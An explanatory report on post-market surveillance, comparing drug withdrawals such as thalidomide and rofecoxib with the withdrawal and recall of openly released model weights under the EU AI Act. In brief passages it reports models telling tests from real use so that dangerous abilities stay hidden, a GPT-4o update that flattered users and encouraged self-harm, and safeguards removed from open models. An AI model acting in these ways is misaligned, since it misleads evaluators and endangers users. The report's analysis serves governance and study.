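# Withdrawal and post-market surveillance for openly released model weights

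## Open weights and the monitoring of medicines: the background

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights the public can download. The weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Post-market surveillance is the collection and analysis of evidence about a product's harms after its release. For medicines it is called pharmacovigilance, and it covers the detection, assessment and prevention of harm. Drug regulators gather reports of suspected harm, search them for patterns and sometimes take a product off the market. Open-weight models also cause harm that nobody foresaw at release, but their users can copy and alter them, which patients do not do with medicines.

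### What a downloaded copy allows

A language model computes its answer by running the user's text through a long chain of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training adjusts them a little at a time until the output is good. After that they stay fixed, and a company can publish them as files. Kimi K2.5, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in early 2026, has 1.04 trillion weights.

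People often call such releases open source, which overstates what they contain. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires, so people who download these models lack what they would need to rebuild them.

Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model offline, with no connection to the developer. Free software such as llama.cpp runs models on people's own devices, and the programmer Simon Willison runs one with 27 billion weights on his laptop. The largest models need servers that few individuals own.

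The holder can also train the model further, or fine-tune it, by adjusting its weights to fit new examples. A Singaporean team made a model for Southeast Asian languages this way, starting from the Qwen weights of the Chinese company Alibaba. Compression is another common change. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each fill about two terabytes; rounded to half a byte each, they fill about 500 gigabytes, with some loss of quality. The holder can also publish the altered files under a new name. Licences frequently allow outside firms to run, host and fine-tune a model commercially, according to *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025), though some set conditions. Meta's Llama licence, for example, has extra requirements for services with over 700 million monthly users. A derivative is a model made from released weights by further training, compression, editing or merging with another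 model.

Users of a hosted model never hold the weights. They send requests to servers run by the developer or another company. The operator can record requests, block some of them, close an account or replace the model overnight. An open-weight developer can publish filters alongside the weights, but anyone running the model can easily switch them off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of access levels, from models no outsider can use to full publication of weights, code and data. At one intermediate level, customers can fine-tune a model that stays on the company's servers.

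Open-weight models are now widely used, and Mozilla estimates that the best of them are about four months behind the best closed ones. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, were open-weight. China's industry ministry counts over 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models, according to People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026). This figure cannot be a count of users, since it exceeds the world's population.

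### One release and the people who handle it

Kimi K2.5 passed through many hands between the laboratory and the user, and each of them could see and control something different.

The developer, Moonshot AI, trained the model, chose the licence and decided when to publish. It knows the training data and test results. On its own paid service it can monitor requests and impose settings, but it sees very little of how the model is used elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, says that after release developers cannot monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace a case of misuse to its source.

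Moonshot had already run into this with an earlier model, K2 Thinking. Users complained of odd benchmark scores, many of which the company traced to wrong settings. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, it then compared its own service with other companies' versions of the same model and found widespread differences. Because it could not correct those companies' servers, it published a set of tests that anyone can run against a provider and promised a public leaderboard of the results. The tests cover tasks such as reading images, doing long calculations and using software tools. They can show that a provider is running a model badly, which is a narrower problem than a model doing harm.

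The files are on Hugging Face, the largest hosting platform for models in the West. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* page there has shown a download count of 5.35 million. A platform can count downloads, restrict them or delete the files, but it cannot see what people do with a model on their own machines. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026), a study of llama.cpp, argues that local software distributes the computing, while Hugging Face still organises how people find and prepare the models they run.

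Derivatives appeared quickly. On 2 February 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA published *Kimi K2.5 NVFP4* (2026), a compressed version, with a notice that it had not developed the original model. The maker of a derivative knows what it changed and can test the result, but it has no direct knowledge of how the original was made. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that about 7% of downloads on Hugging Face go to models at least two rounds of modification away from the original.

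Other companies run the model for customers, including NVIDIA, which offers it as a trial service under its own terms, and Fireworks AI, which rents out computing for models. Like the operator of any hosted model, these companies can log requests, filter them and cut people off, but only among their own customers. Their technical choices also affect the answers, and Willison (2026) complains that even knowing how far a host has compressed a model may not be enough to predict how well it will perform.

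Next are application builders, such as Cursor, an American company that sells a coding tool. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company chose a base for a new model, Composer 2. Cursor compared candidates on coding knowledge, on how well they predicted its own code and on how they ran, and picked Kimi K2.5. It then trained the model further, first on a large body of code and then by trial and error on programming tasks. Cursor did this through Fireworks, under a commercial agreement that Moonshot confirmed in a statement Willison reproduces. An application builder can see how people use its product, and it decides what the model may do inside the product and what to tell users.

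Cursor's launch post of 19 March 2026 did not name Kimi. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that within hours an outside developer intercepted traffic between the Cursor program and its servers and found an identifier containing "kimi-k2p5". eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor confirmed the connection and that a co-founder called the omission a mistake.

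The secrecy did no known harm, but it matters for surveillance. End users can often only see the model's answers and stop using it. If a user of Composer 2 had found a dangerous fault on the first day, they would naturally have complained to Cursor. They could not have known whether the fault came from Moonshot's training, from Cursor's, or from the way Fireworks ran the model, and Moonshot might never have heard of it. Someone who runs the weights at home is host, builder and user at once, so nobody else is in a position to notice a fault.

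### Why medicines need watching after approval

A new medicine is tested in people before it reaches the market, but drug regulators know that these trials miss things. According to *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics*, most trials enrol fewer than 3,000 people, or a few dozen where the disease is rare, and most last no more than a year. They also leave out many of the people who will later take the drug, such as pregnant women, patients with other illnesses or on several medicines, and people who smoke or drink heavily.

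Enrolling more people in a one-year trial will not reveal a harm that takes three years to develop. A dangerous interaction with a common heart drug will also be missed if the trial excludes everyone who takes that drug. *Computing limits on medicine risks based on collections of individual case reports* notes that even studies of very large populations are likely to be too small for many important adverse effects. This is one reason regulators also collect reports from doctors and patients.

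For rare harms, a short calculation gives the size of the blind spot. Suppose that a harm strikes each patient independently with probability *p*. The chance that all *n* patients in a trial escape it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest value of *p* that remains plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives this exact form. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so the answer is almost exactly 3/*n* for all but the smallest trials. Drug-safety staff call this the rule of three. If no case appears among 3,000 people, the harm could still affect up to 3 in 3,000, or 1 in 1,000 (the exact formula gives 1 in 1,002). If a million people then take the drug, a thousand of them could suffer a harm that the trial never recorded. Trials are even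 more likely to miss rarer harms. If a drug injures 1 patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 has about a 74% chance of recording no case.

The rule of three can also help investigators plan how many patients to follow. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller already on sale, set out to follow 1,250 patients. If none of them had developed liver problems, the true rate would have been below 2.4 per 1,000 with 95% confidence. But the rule is only useful when the count is zero, and the investigators expected about 16 cases because some of these patients would have had liver trouble anyway. They therefore added a comparison group that did not take the drug.

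The rule's result is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower or zero. The rule also assumes that the investigators would have detected any case that occurred. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a "no serious adverse effects" claim to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked. The rule must also be applied separately to each subgroup, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out. If 150 of the 3,000 people were over eighty and none of them was harmed, the trial rules out only harms more common than 1 in 50 for that age group. If the trial included no pregnant women, it cannot rule out any harm to them.

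### The same gap in testing models

Developers test models before release by putting questions to them and checking the answers. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a typical test set has hundreds to thousands of questions, while a widely used model handles billions of requests a day. The rule of three also applies here. If a model gives no dangerous answer to 1,000 test questions, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, which would mean three million failures for every billion requests. This estimate holds only if the test questions are a fair sample of what people will ask.

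Model testers have one advantage over drug testers, which is that they can put the same question to a model thousands of times. A question that a model refuses 999 times may get a harmful answer on the thousandth. Jones and colleagues estimated the probability of a harmful answer for each question in a small set, then used the trend in the ten highest probabilities to forecast the worst case in a much larger set. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. This improves on counting failures and finding none, but a factor of ten is still a wide margin, and the method assumes that test questions and real ones come from the same source.

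That assumption is fragile. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that rewording a harmful question without changing its meaning can shift the probability of a harmful answer, although estimates over many questions predicted the risk on new ones fairly accurately. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, according to Bengio and colleagues, so a dangerous ability may not appear in testing. Drug trials have no close counterpart to this problem.

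With open weights, the product itself can also change after testing. A patient takes the same compound that the trial examined, but the user of a derivative runs a model that did not exist when the developer did its testing, and whoever made the derivative may have tested only what they were selling. Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards. Others remove the safeguards on purpose, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of published text models altered in this way. Tse and colleagues want developers to test a range of possible variants before release, including some whose safeguards they have deliberately removed. This is sensible and should catch the worst of the foreseeable cases, but it cannot cover every later combination of training data, tools and users, just as a trial cannot enrol every future patient.

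So some harms will be discovered only in use. After an update to GPT-4o, a hosted OpenAI model, in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over three million downloads a month, whose existing copies the company has no reliable way to recall. With GPT-4o, somebody noticed the fault and OpenAI could then act on it for every user at once. With open-weight models, it is unclear how anyone can notice harm after release and what anyone can then do about it.

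## How drugs are withdrawn, and how well it has worked

Drug regulators have worked on both problems since the 1960s. Their strongest measure is withdrawal, which stops further supply of a product, and they use it sparingly. *How safe are new drugs?* (Lexchin, 2014) counted 528 new drugs that Canada approved between 1990 and 2009. By late 2013, 22 of them, or about 4%, had left the market, nearly all for safety reasons.

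### From a new warning to the loss of a licence

A company needs a licence to sell a medicine, and a regulator grants one when it judges that the benefits outweigh the harms. If a new harm is discovered, the regulator reconsiders. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) describes the regulator's options. The mildest is to make the company add the harm to the product information, the official instructions to doctors for using the drug. The regulator can go further and require a warning that doctors should take a precaution, such as regular liver tests, or a contraindication, which is stronger because it rules out the drug entirely for some patients. It can also make the company write directly to doctors or, in the United States, print a boxed warning, the most prominent kind.

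If information is not enough, the regulator can restrict the drug to certain illnesses or certain groups of patients. It can also suspend sales during an investigation, or end them by revoking the licence. Neither step has to be permanent. Natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug, went off the market after some patients died and later returned with new safeguards, because regulators still thought it did more good than harm.

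*Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency* (Montané and Santesmases, 2023) describes how an expert committee chooses between these measures. If the committee finds the risk acceptable, it informs doctors and recommends precautions. If the risk is acceptable only under some conditions, it restricts the drug to those conditions. If the harms outweigh the benefits, it withdraws the drug. Of the 92 alerts that Spain issued between 2013 and 2019, 45% changed the product information and eight led to a withdrawal.

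Regulators do not always take these steps one at a time. Half of Lexchin's 22 drugs were withdrawn without a serious warning first. For the other half, the median time from warning to withdrawal was 329 days, but cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug that destroyed muscle, was withdrawn only 23 days after its warning.

Companies often stop selling a drug before the regulator forces them to. *US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026) found 166 drugs that left the American market between 1955 and 2026. Manufacturers stopped selling 88 of them, often for commercial reasons, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withdrew the other 78. A manufacturer that stops selling a drug generally keeps its approval and can resume sales fairly easily, unless the FDA decides that safety or poor efficacy was the real reason. After an FDA withdrawal, the company has to apply for approval again.

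### Thalidomide: a rare and distinctive injury

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. It advertised the drug to doctors as safer than other sedatives and deliberately gave the impression that pregnant women could take it, according to *Life situation of women impaired by Thalidomide embryopathy in North Rhine-Westphalia*. Many women took it for morning sickness. Animal tests had found nothing alarming, and *Thalidomide upper limb embryopathy* notes that nobody screened the drug in humans before the authorities approved it.

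Around 1960, doctors in Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium began to see babies whose hands grew directly from their shoulders. This condition, phocomelia, had been very rare. People suspected heredity, pollution and nuclear radiation, according to *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)*, a biographical article on an American doctor who went to Europe to investigate. In November 1961 the German physician Widukind Lenz linked the condition to thalidomide. The drug stops the growth of arms and legs if the mother takes it between about day 35 and day 49 of pregnancy.

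An Australian doctor, William McBride, reached the same conclusion independently and wrote to *The Lancet*. According to *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance*, he put the rate of malformations at about 1.5% of babies normally and up to 20% when the mother had taken thalidomide. One attentive doctor with a modest number of patients could see the pattern because the difference was so large and the injury so unusual.

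Thalidomide left the German market in late November 1961, and several other countries removed it over the following months. By then it had harmed some 10,000 children, according to *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil*. Although this was close to the best case for detection by alert doctors, it still took about four years from launch. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* describes an earlier hint of toxicity in a letter to the *British Medical Journal* from Leslie Florence, whose patients had developed tingling in their feet and hands after taking thalidomide for eight months or more. Their symptoms eased when they stopped taking it. But these were signs of nerve damage in adults, and nothing in the letter pointed to harm to unborn children.

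The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had strong doubts about the drug's safety in pregnancy. Congress still tightened the law in 1962, requiring more safety testing and substantial evidence that a new drug works. Elsewhere, governments set up organised reporting systems to replace occasional letters from worried doctors. *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* recounts that Britain's Medicines Act did not take effect until 1971 and covered only new drugs. Thousands of older drugs stayed in use, and officials did not finish reviewing them until 1990.

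Thalidomide returned to medical use after a doctor reported in 1965 that it was effective against an inflammatory complication of leprosy. The balance of benefit and harm was quite different for those patients.

### Rofecoxib: more of a common illness

The American company Merck developed the arthritis drug rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, to avoid the stomach bleeding that older painkillers such as ibuprofen can cause. The FDA approved it in May 1999.

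The early trials were too small and too short to settle whether rofecoxib was safe for the heart. Bruce Psaty, an epidemiologist, reviewed them in his testimony in *FDA, Merck and Vioxx* (2004), the record of a Senate Finance Committee hearing held seven weeks after the withdrawal. In the six-week trials, 12 of 1,631 patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, a stroke or a similar event, against 1 of 412 on a placebo. The rate was three times as high, but one more case in the placebo group would have halved that ratio. Before approval, the FDA's medical reviewer had written that only a larger body of data could answer the question.

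A larger trial, called VIGOR, was already under way. Merck gave rofecoxib to 4,047 patients with rheumatoid arthritis and naproxen, an older painkiller, to another 4,029, and followed them for an average of eight months. Rofecoxib did protect the stomach, but patients taking it had heart attacks at a rate of 0.74 per 100 patients a year, five times the rate of 0.15 on naproxen. Psaty calculated that treating 1,000 patients for a year with rofecoxib instead of naproxen would lead to 24 fewer stomach and bowel events and six more heart attacks.

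VIGOR had no placebo group, since patients in that much pain would have left the trial. Its result could therefore mean that rofecoxib caused heart attacks, that naproxen prevented them, or both. Merck concluded that naproxen was protective. Psaty thought this highly unlikely, because Merck's own scientists had put the benefit of aspirin, a proven heart drug, at only 25 to 30%, far too little to explain a fivefold gap.

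The FDA received the results in June 2000 and discussed them with its advisers in February 2001. The label changed in April 2002, 22 months after the results arrived. The new text went under "Precautions", with no boxed warning. Gurkirpal Singh, a Stanford rheumatologist, blamed a process that required the regulator to negotiate the wording with the company.

Reports from individual doctors did little to speed up the withdrawal of rofecoxib. A doctor who sees a baby with no arms will look for a cause. But a heart attack in an elderly patient with arthritis has many ordinary explanations, and few doctors would suspect the painkiller. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, searched the World Health Organization's database of suspected reactions. Reports linking rofecoxib to heart attacks passed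 the usual statistical threshold only in the last quarter of 2004, after the drug had been withdrawn. Of the 2,422 reports, 93% concerned heart attacks that happened before the withdrawal but were reported only after the danger became public. The search may have missed some early reports, because the diagnostic terms the researchers list do not include plain "myocardial infarction".

A randomised trial called APPROVe settled the matter, though Merck was running it to test whether rofecoxib could prevent growths in the bowel from coming back. Merck gave 1,287 patients the drug and 1,299 a placebo. The two groups began to diverge after about 18 months. Patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks or strokes at a rate of 1.08 per 100 a year, against 0.48 on placebo. The trial's safety board recommended stopping, and on 30 September 2004 Merck withdrew the drug worldwide. (The FDA's testimony describes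 the withdrawal as voluntary, although Bindel and Seifert count rofecoxib among the drugs that the FDA banned.) Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, said the company could probably have kept selling it with a new label, according to KFF Health News' *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns*.

At the hearing, the FDA's Sandra Kweder credited the discovery to the agency's vigilance in requiring long-term trials. Singh called it a lucky break, since Merck had designed APPROVe to find a new use for the drug and had not made it large enough to look for heart attacks. Singh's account is more convincing. The FDA did require Merck to monitor the heart in its trials, but nobody had run a large trial to answer the question that VIGOR had raised four years earlier.

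Estimates of the harm from rofecoxib vary widely. David Graham, a safety researcher at the FDA, told the Senate Finance Committee that his study implied nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. Using the risks from Merck's two trials, he got 88,000 to 139,000. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real-World Data*, mention a possible 1.3 million extra heart attacks and strokes worldwide. That figure is probably much too high, because it multiplies the excess in APPROVe by 80 million users, many of whom must have taken the drug for far less time than the trial's patients.

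Graham and Kweder also disagreed about how much proof a regulator needs. Graham complained that the FDA treated a drug as safe until someone showed with 95% certainty that it was not, which he compared to leaving the umbrella at home unless the chance of rain is at least 95%. Kweder replied that studies of patient records struggle to separate a drug's effect from those of smoking, high blood pressure and diabetes, and that placebo-controlled trials were the best chance of an answer. She was right about the quality of the evidence, but patients kept taking the drug while the FDA waited for better evidence, and about two million were still taking it when Merck stopped sales.

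Patient records might have shortened the wait. Patadia and colleagues found a strong association in European health records from the third quarter of 2000. Moslemzadeh and colleagues used British records to compare each patient's use of rofecoxib just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patient's use in earlier months. This method could detect the risk within two years of launch, while a more conventional comparison between patients took three. Both teams knew which risk to look for, which makes it much easier to find. The European analysis also did not correct for other differences between users and non-users.

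### The record across hundreds of drugs

Thalidomide and rofecoxib are famous partly because they did so much harm. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) looked at withdrawals more broadly in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*. They searched the World Health Organization's lists, regulators' websites, textbooks and medical journals for products that companies or regulators had withdrawn since 1950. They found 644 and kept 462, after excluding mainly herbal and non-prescription products and drugs that companies had dropped for commercial reasons. For each one they recorded the best evidence of harm available before the first withdrawal, the countries that acted and the dates.

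For 330 of the 462 products (71%), the best evidence was case reports, in which doctors describe what happened to particular patients. Only 33 withdrawals rested on a randomised trial or a systematic review. Reliance on case reports has declined, from 85% of products launched in the 1950s to 35% of those launched from 2000 to 2008, though that last group has only 26 products. Regulators have been willing to act on weak evidence, at the risk of needlessly taking a useful drug away from patients. They could seldom count on anyone to produce better evidence. In their earlier study, Onakpoya and colleagues cite a review of 63 suspected reactions that medical journals described in 1997. Researchers had followed up only 11 of them in any detail.

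The median time from the first report of a reaction to the first withdrawal anywhere was six years, but three years for drugs launched after 1960. Part of that improvement may not be real, because the study could include a drug launched in 2005 only if it was withdrawn within about nine years, so the slowest cases among newer drugs are missing. The researchers found that first reports now appear sooner after launch, but they saw no consistent shortening of the delay between report and withdrawal.

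Countries also disagreed about which drugs to withdraw. Only 43 products (9%) were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 (39%) were withdrawn in a single country. The researchers had no data on where each product was approved, so some of those 179 may never have been sold anywhere else. But some disagreements are well documented. The diabetes drug troglitazone, for example, was withdrawn in Britain in December 1997 because it was destroying patients' livers. The United States kept the drug on sale until March 2000, relying on liver tests and other precautions that Graham testified were useless.

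Withdrawal is often slow even when patients die. The 2015 study by Onakpoya and colleagues covers 95 drugs for which death was a stated reason for withdrawal. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 31 (38%) were withdrawn in at least one country within a year of the first reported death, but 38 (47%) took more than two years. Only 26 of the 95 were withdrawn worldwide, and at least 16 remained on sale in some countries after at least two others had withdrawn them. The first recorded death from the painkiller metamizole was in 1952, and Norway and Sweden withdrew the drug in 1974. Sweden allowed it back on the market in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999, while other countries kept it on sale with a changed label.

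Some of this disagreement is reasonable. A reaction may be more common in one population than in another, and a poor country may have no affordable substitute. Onakpoya and colleagues also point to commercial interests and weak regulators. They suggest that an agency could suspend a drug temporarily after a reported death while it asks other agencies what they have seen.

Withdrawn drugs even appear on official lists of recommended drugs. Many governments publish an essential medicines list of the drugs that should meet the population's most important needs. Charles, Onakpoya and colleagues (2019), in *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries*, checked 137 national lists against the 462 products. All but one list contained at least one drug that another country had withdrawn or refused to approve. Those 136 lists had a median of five such drugs and a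 maximum of 44. At least one list included each of 97 such drugs, even though the researchers had excluded any that the World Health Organization recommends.

The 136 governments were not necessarily recommending harmful drugs. Bangladesh banned the antibiotic neomycin in 1982, for example, but 105 countries list it, perhaps with good reason. A list may also be out of date, or doctors may ignore it. It is harder to justify listing the 11 drugs that had gone off the market worldwide. Syria's 2008 list still included rofecoxib. Thioridazine, an antipsychotic that disturbs the heart's rhythm, went off the market worldwide in 2005 but was on 39 lists, including the 2017 lists of Mozambique and Tanzania.

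### What withdrawal relies on

Most of these delays come before the decision to withdraw. Once Merck had decided to withdraw rofecoxib, it acted quickly, telling the FDA on 28 September 2004 and announcing the withdrawal two days later. The European records that Patadia and colleagues studied contain no new heart attacks after 2004 in people taking the drug.

Rofecoxib was easier to withdraw because a single company made it and could stop supply worldwide. A regulator that wants to remove an old drug with many manufacturers has to deal with each of them. There are usually few enough to find, though, because making medicines requires a factory and selling them legally requires a licence.

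Patients also got the drug through pharmacies and doctors, whom the authorities could reach. In Malta, according to the Malta Medicines Authority, the local distributor alerted doctors through a professional network and by email, and a letter went to every doctor and pharmacist. A patient who missed the news would still have found out when the next prescription was due. Reaching patients this way works less well where people buy medicines without a prescription, as surveys in Nigeria found many do with antibiotics. It also requires a regulator with the means to act. Onakpoya and colleagues (2016) cite a World Health Organization estimate that 39% of African countries lack adequate regulatory capacity, and found 63 products withdrawn in Africa, compared with 309 in Europe.

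Finally, medicines run out, and patients cannot copy them. A patient who ignores every warning has perhaps a few weeks of tablets left, and any that go unused eventually expire. A regulator that stops supply will therefore end most use within months, even if it retrieves no packets.

Even with all these advantages, withdrawal has usually come years after the first report and has often happened in some countries but not others. It has still been worth doing, because each country that removes a dangerous drug protects its own patients. A measure for open weights that comes late or misses some copies can likewise be worth taking, and is better judged by how much harmful use it prevents.

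## What withdrawal and recall can mean for copied weights

People who call for the withdrawal of a harmful model may mean that nobody else should get it, or that the people who already have it should lose it. Product law calls the first a withdrawal, which stops further supply, and the second a recall, which retrieves or disables what customers already hold. With medicines the difference soon disappears because patients finish their tablets, but weights don't run out, so people can keep using a model long after its developer has withdrawn it.

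### The words in American and European law

American officials use these words differently from European ones. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, by Chen, Teng and colleagues, quotes the FDA's rule, which defines a recall as a company's removal or correction of a product that breaks the law badly enough for the agency to take legal action, such as seizing it. The rule excludes what it calls a market withdrawal. The definition therefore depends on how serious the breach is. It also covers repairs, so a company that fixes a faulty product on the customer's premises has recalled it, even though the customer never gives it back.

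European law distinguishes withdrawal from recall by where the product is. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the definitions in the EU's AI Act, describes a withdrawal as any measure meant to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A recall is any measure meant to get a system back from its deployers, take it out of service or disable it. This distinction is more useful for weights, because the important question is who holds a copy.

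The Act's definitions of withdrawal and recall fit copied weights awkwardly. Both cover AI systems, meaning working products such as chatbots, and neither mentions models. The definition of recall refers to "deployers", the people and organisations that use a system, but the Act excludes anyone who uses one for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who runs a model at home as a hobby therefore seems to fall outside the recall definition. Both definitions also depend on what a measure is meant to achieve, so a company that asks its customers to delete their copies has arguably carried out a recall even if they all ignore the request.

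### What the European Commission can demand

*Article 93* of the Act does give the European Commission a power over models themselves. The Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its supply, withdraw it or recall it. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can do a wide range of tasks competently. Its provider is whoever develops it and puts it on the market under their own name, even free of charge. The Commission may first hold talks with the provider. If the model poses a risk across the EU and the provider offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case.

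According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with such a request can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, did not change either article or the definitions of withdrawal and recall. The Commission can therefore still request the recall of a model, but the Act does not define recall for models. The natural solution is to borrow the definition for systems. An open-weight developer could then comply by deleting its own files and publicly asking everyone else to delete theirs. Because a fine requires intent or negligence, a developer that did all it could would presumably avoid one, even if thousands of copies stayed in use.

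The amendment did add powers over finished systems. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, now supervises most systems whose maker also developed the model inside them, and it can withdraw or recall them. These would include a chatbot that Moonshot AI offered in Europe on its own Kimi model. If an unrelated company built a chatbot on the same weights, national authorities would usually be responsible for it, so several authorities might have to deal with a single fault in the weights.

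The amendment makes an explicit allowance for open releases in one place. It bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the provider did not intend this use and took reasonable precautions. When people get round those precautions, the provider should correct the problem, but the preamble limits this to corrections that are reasonable given how the provider released the system, and mentions open-source releases as an example. It is fair not to expect the impossible of developers, but this also makes the duty to correct weakest for open releases, which are the hardest to correct.

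### Five ways to withdraw a model

Withdrawing an open-weight model, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, can mean any of five acts, and different people control each one.

Moonshot could delete the model's files from its Hugging Face page without anyone's permission, and the Commission could use Article 93 to put pressure on it if it refused. Deleting the files would stop new downloads from that page, but everyone who had already downloaded the model would keep their copy. NVIDIA's compressed version would also still be available, because NVIDIA publishes it from its own account.

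Hugging Face could remove that version too, along with any other derivatives it recognised. A hosting platform controls its own servers, so it can enforce its rules without going to court. It is less clear whether the Commission could order the removal under Article 93, because that article applies to providers and a site that only stores other people's files may not count as one. Other people could also upload the files elsewhere. The Act treats a model as available on the market only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, so a private person who shares a copy as a hobby may not be covered.

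The companies that run Kimi for customers, such as Fireworks AI, could each end their service overnight, and their customers would lose access as they would with a closed model. Moonshot can require this only where a contract allows it. Otherwise it has to persuade the companies, or regulators have to act in each country where the companies operate. A customer who loses one service can switch to another, or rent a server and load the weights onto it.

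Only the owner of the rights can end the licence, and the licence may not allow it. Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence, grants its permissions irrevocably to people who keep to its terms. A developer that can end a licence still has to find the people who keep using the weights and take them to court, perhaps abroad. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, gives the example of Meta, whose licence prohibited military use but whose models allegedly ended up in Chinese military work anyway. Losing the licence would worry an established company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but the file would still run exactly as before.

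The remaining act is to delete or disable the copies on other people's machines. It is the only one of the five that amounts to a recall, and the person who holds the copy usually has to do it. The developer cannot switch the weights off because they run offline, and Özcan and colleagues write that open weights come with "no undo button". A court can order a known company to delete its copy and can send inspectors, but they may miss a second copy on another disk. Nobody can send inspectors to users whose names were never recorded.

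The other four acts can still prevent a lot of harm. Suppose 80% of a model's use goes through companies that run it for customers, and companies with 90% of that business agree to stop running it. If their customers do not go elsewhere, 72% of the model's use ends.

Whether harm falls by as much depends on the fault. If the model gives wrong advice about drug doses, most users will be glad to switch because they do not want the fault. If the model helps people write malicious software, the people who want that help have the strongest reason to keep a copy, so total use might fall by 72% while harmful use hardly falls.

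### Hosted models: one switch for everyone

In European terms, OpenAI both withdrew and recalled a faulty GPT-4o update when it restored the earlier version in April 2025. It could do both in a single step because users had never held a copy. Under the American definition, this resembles a correction. OpenAI could withdraw the open-weight gpt-oss-120b but not recall it, although Casper and colleagues note that ending service can make such a model much less accessible. The difference comes from how OpenAI released the two models, since its skill and willingness to act were presumably the same.

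A government can also order a company to cut off access to hosted models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order that the company received on 12 June 2026. Citing national security, the government told Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic decided that it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer, and it announced the same day that it was doing so. Its other models stayed available.

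Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and objected to this as grounds for "recalling" a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome, and the government's letter gave no details to check the company's account against. On 30 June, Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department had lifted the restrictions after a review.

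The episode lasted 18 days. Whether or not the order was justified, the government could reverse it, much as drug regulators let natalizumab return to the market. Being able to reverse an order makes it easier to defend acting on uncertain evidence, although customers who relied on the models still had to manage without them. A similar order against an open-weight model would do less good, because law-abiding companies would stop using the model but anyone determined to misuse it could keep using a copy they already had.

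### AI medical devices: products with known owners

Medical devices that contain AI fall between hosted models and open weights. The customer has the product, but the manufacturer usually knows who the customer is. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 82% of registered AI medical devices are for radiology or cardiology. Most buyers are therefore likely to be hospitals and clinics, which the manufacturer can contact and whose equipment it can repair.

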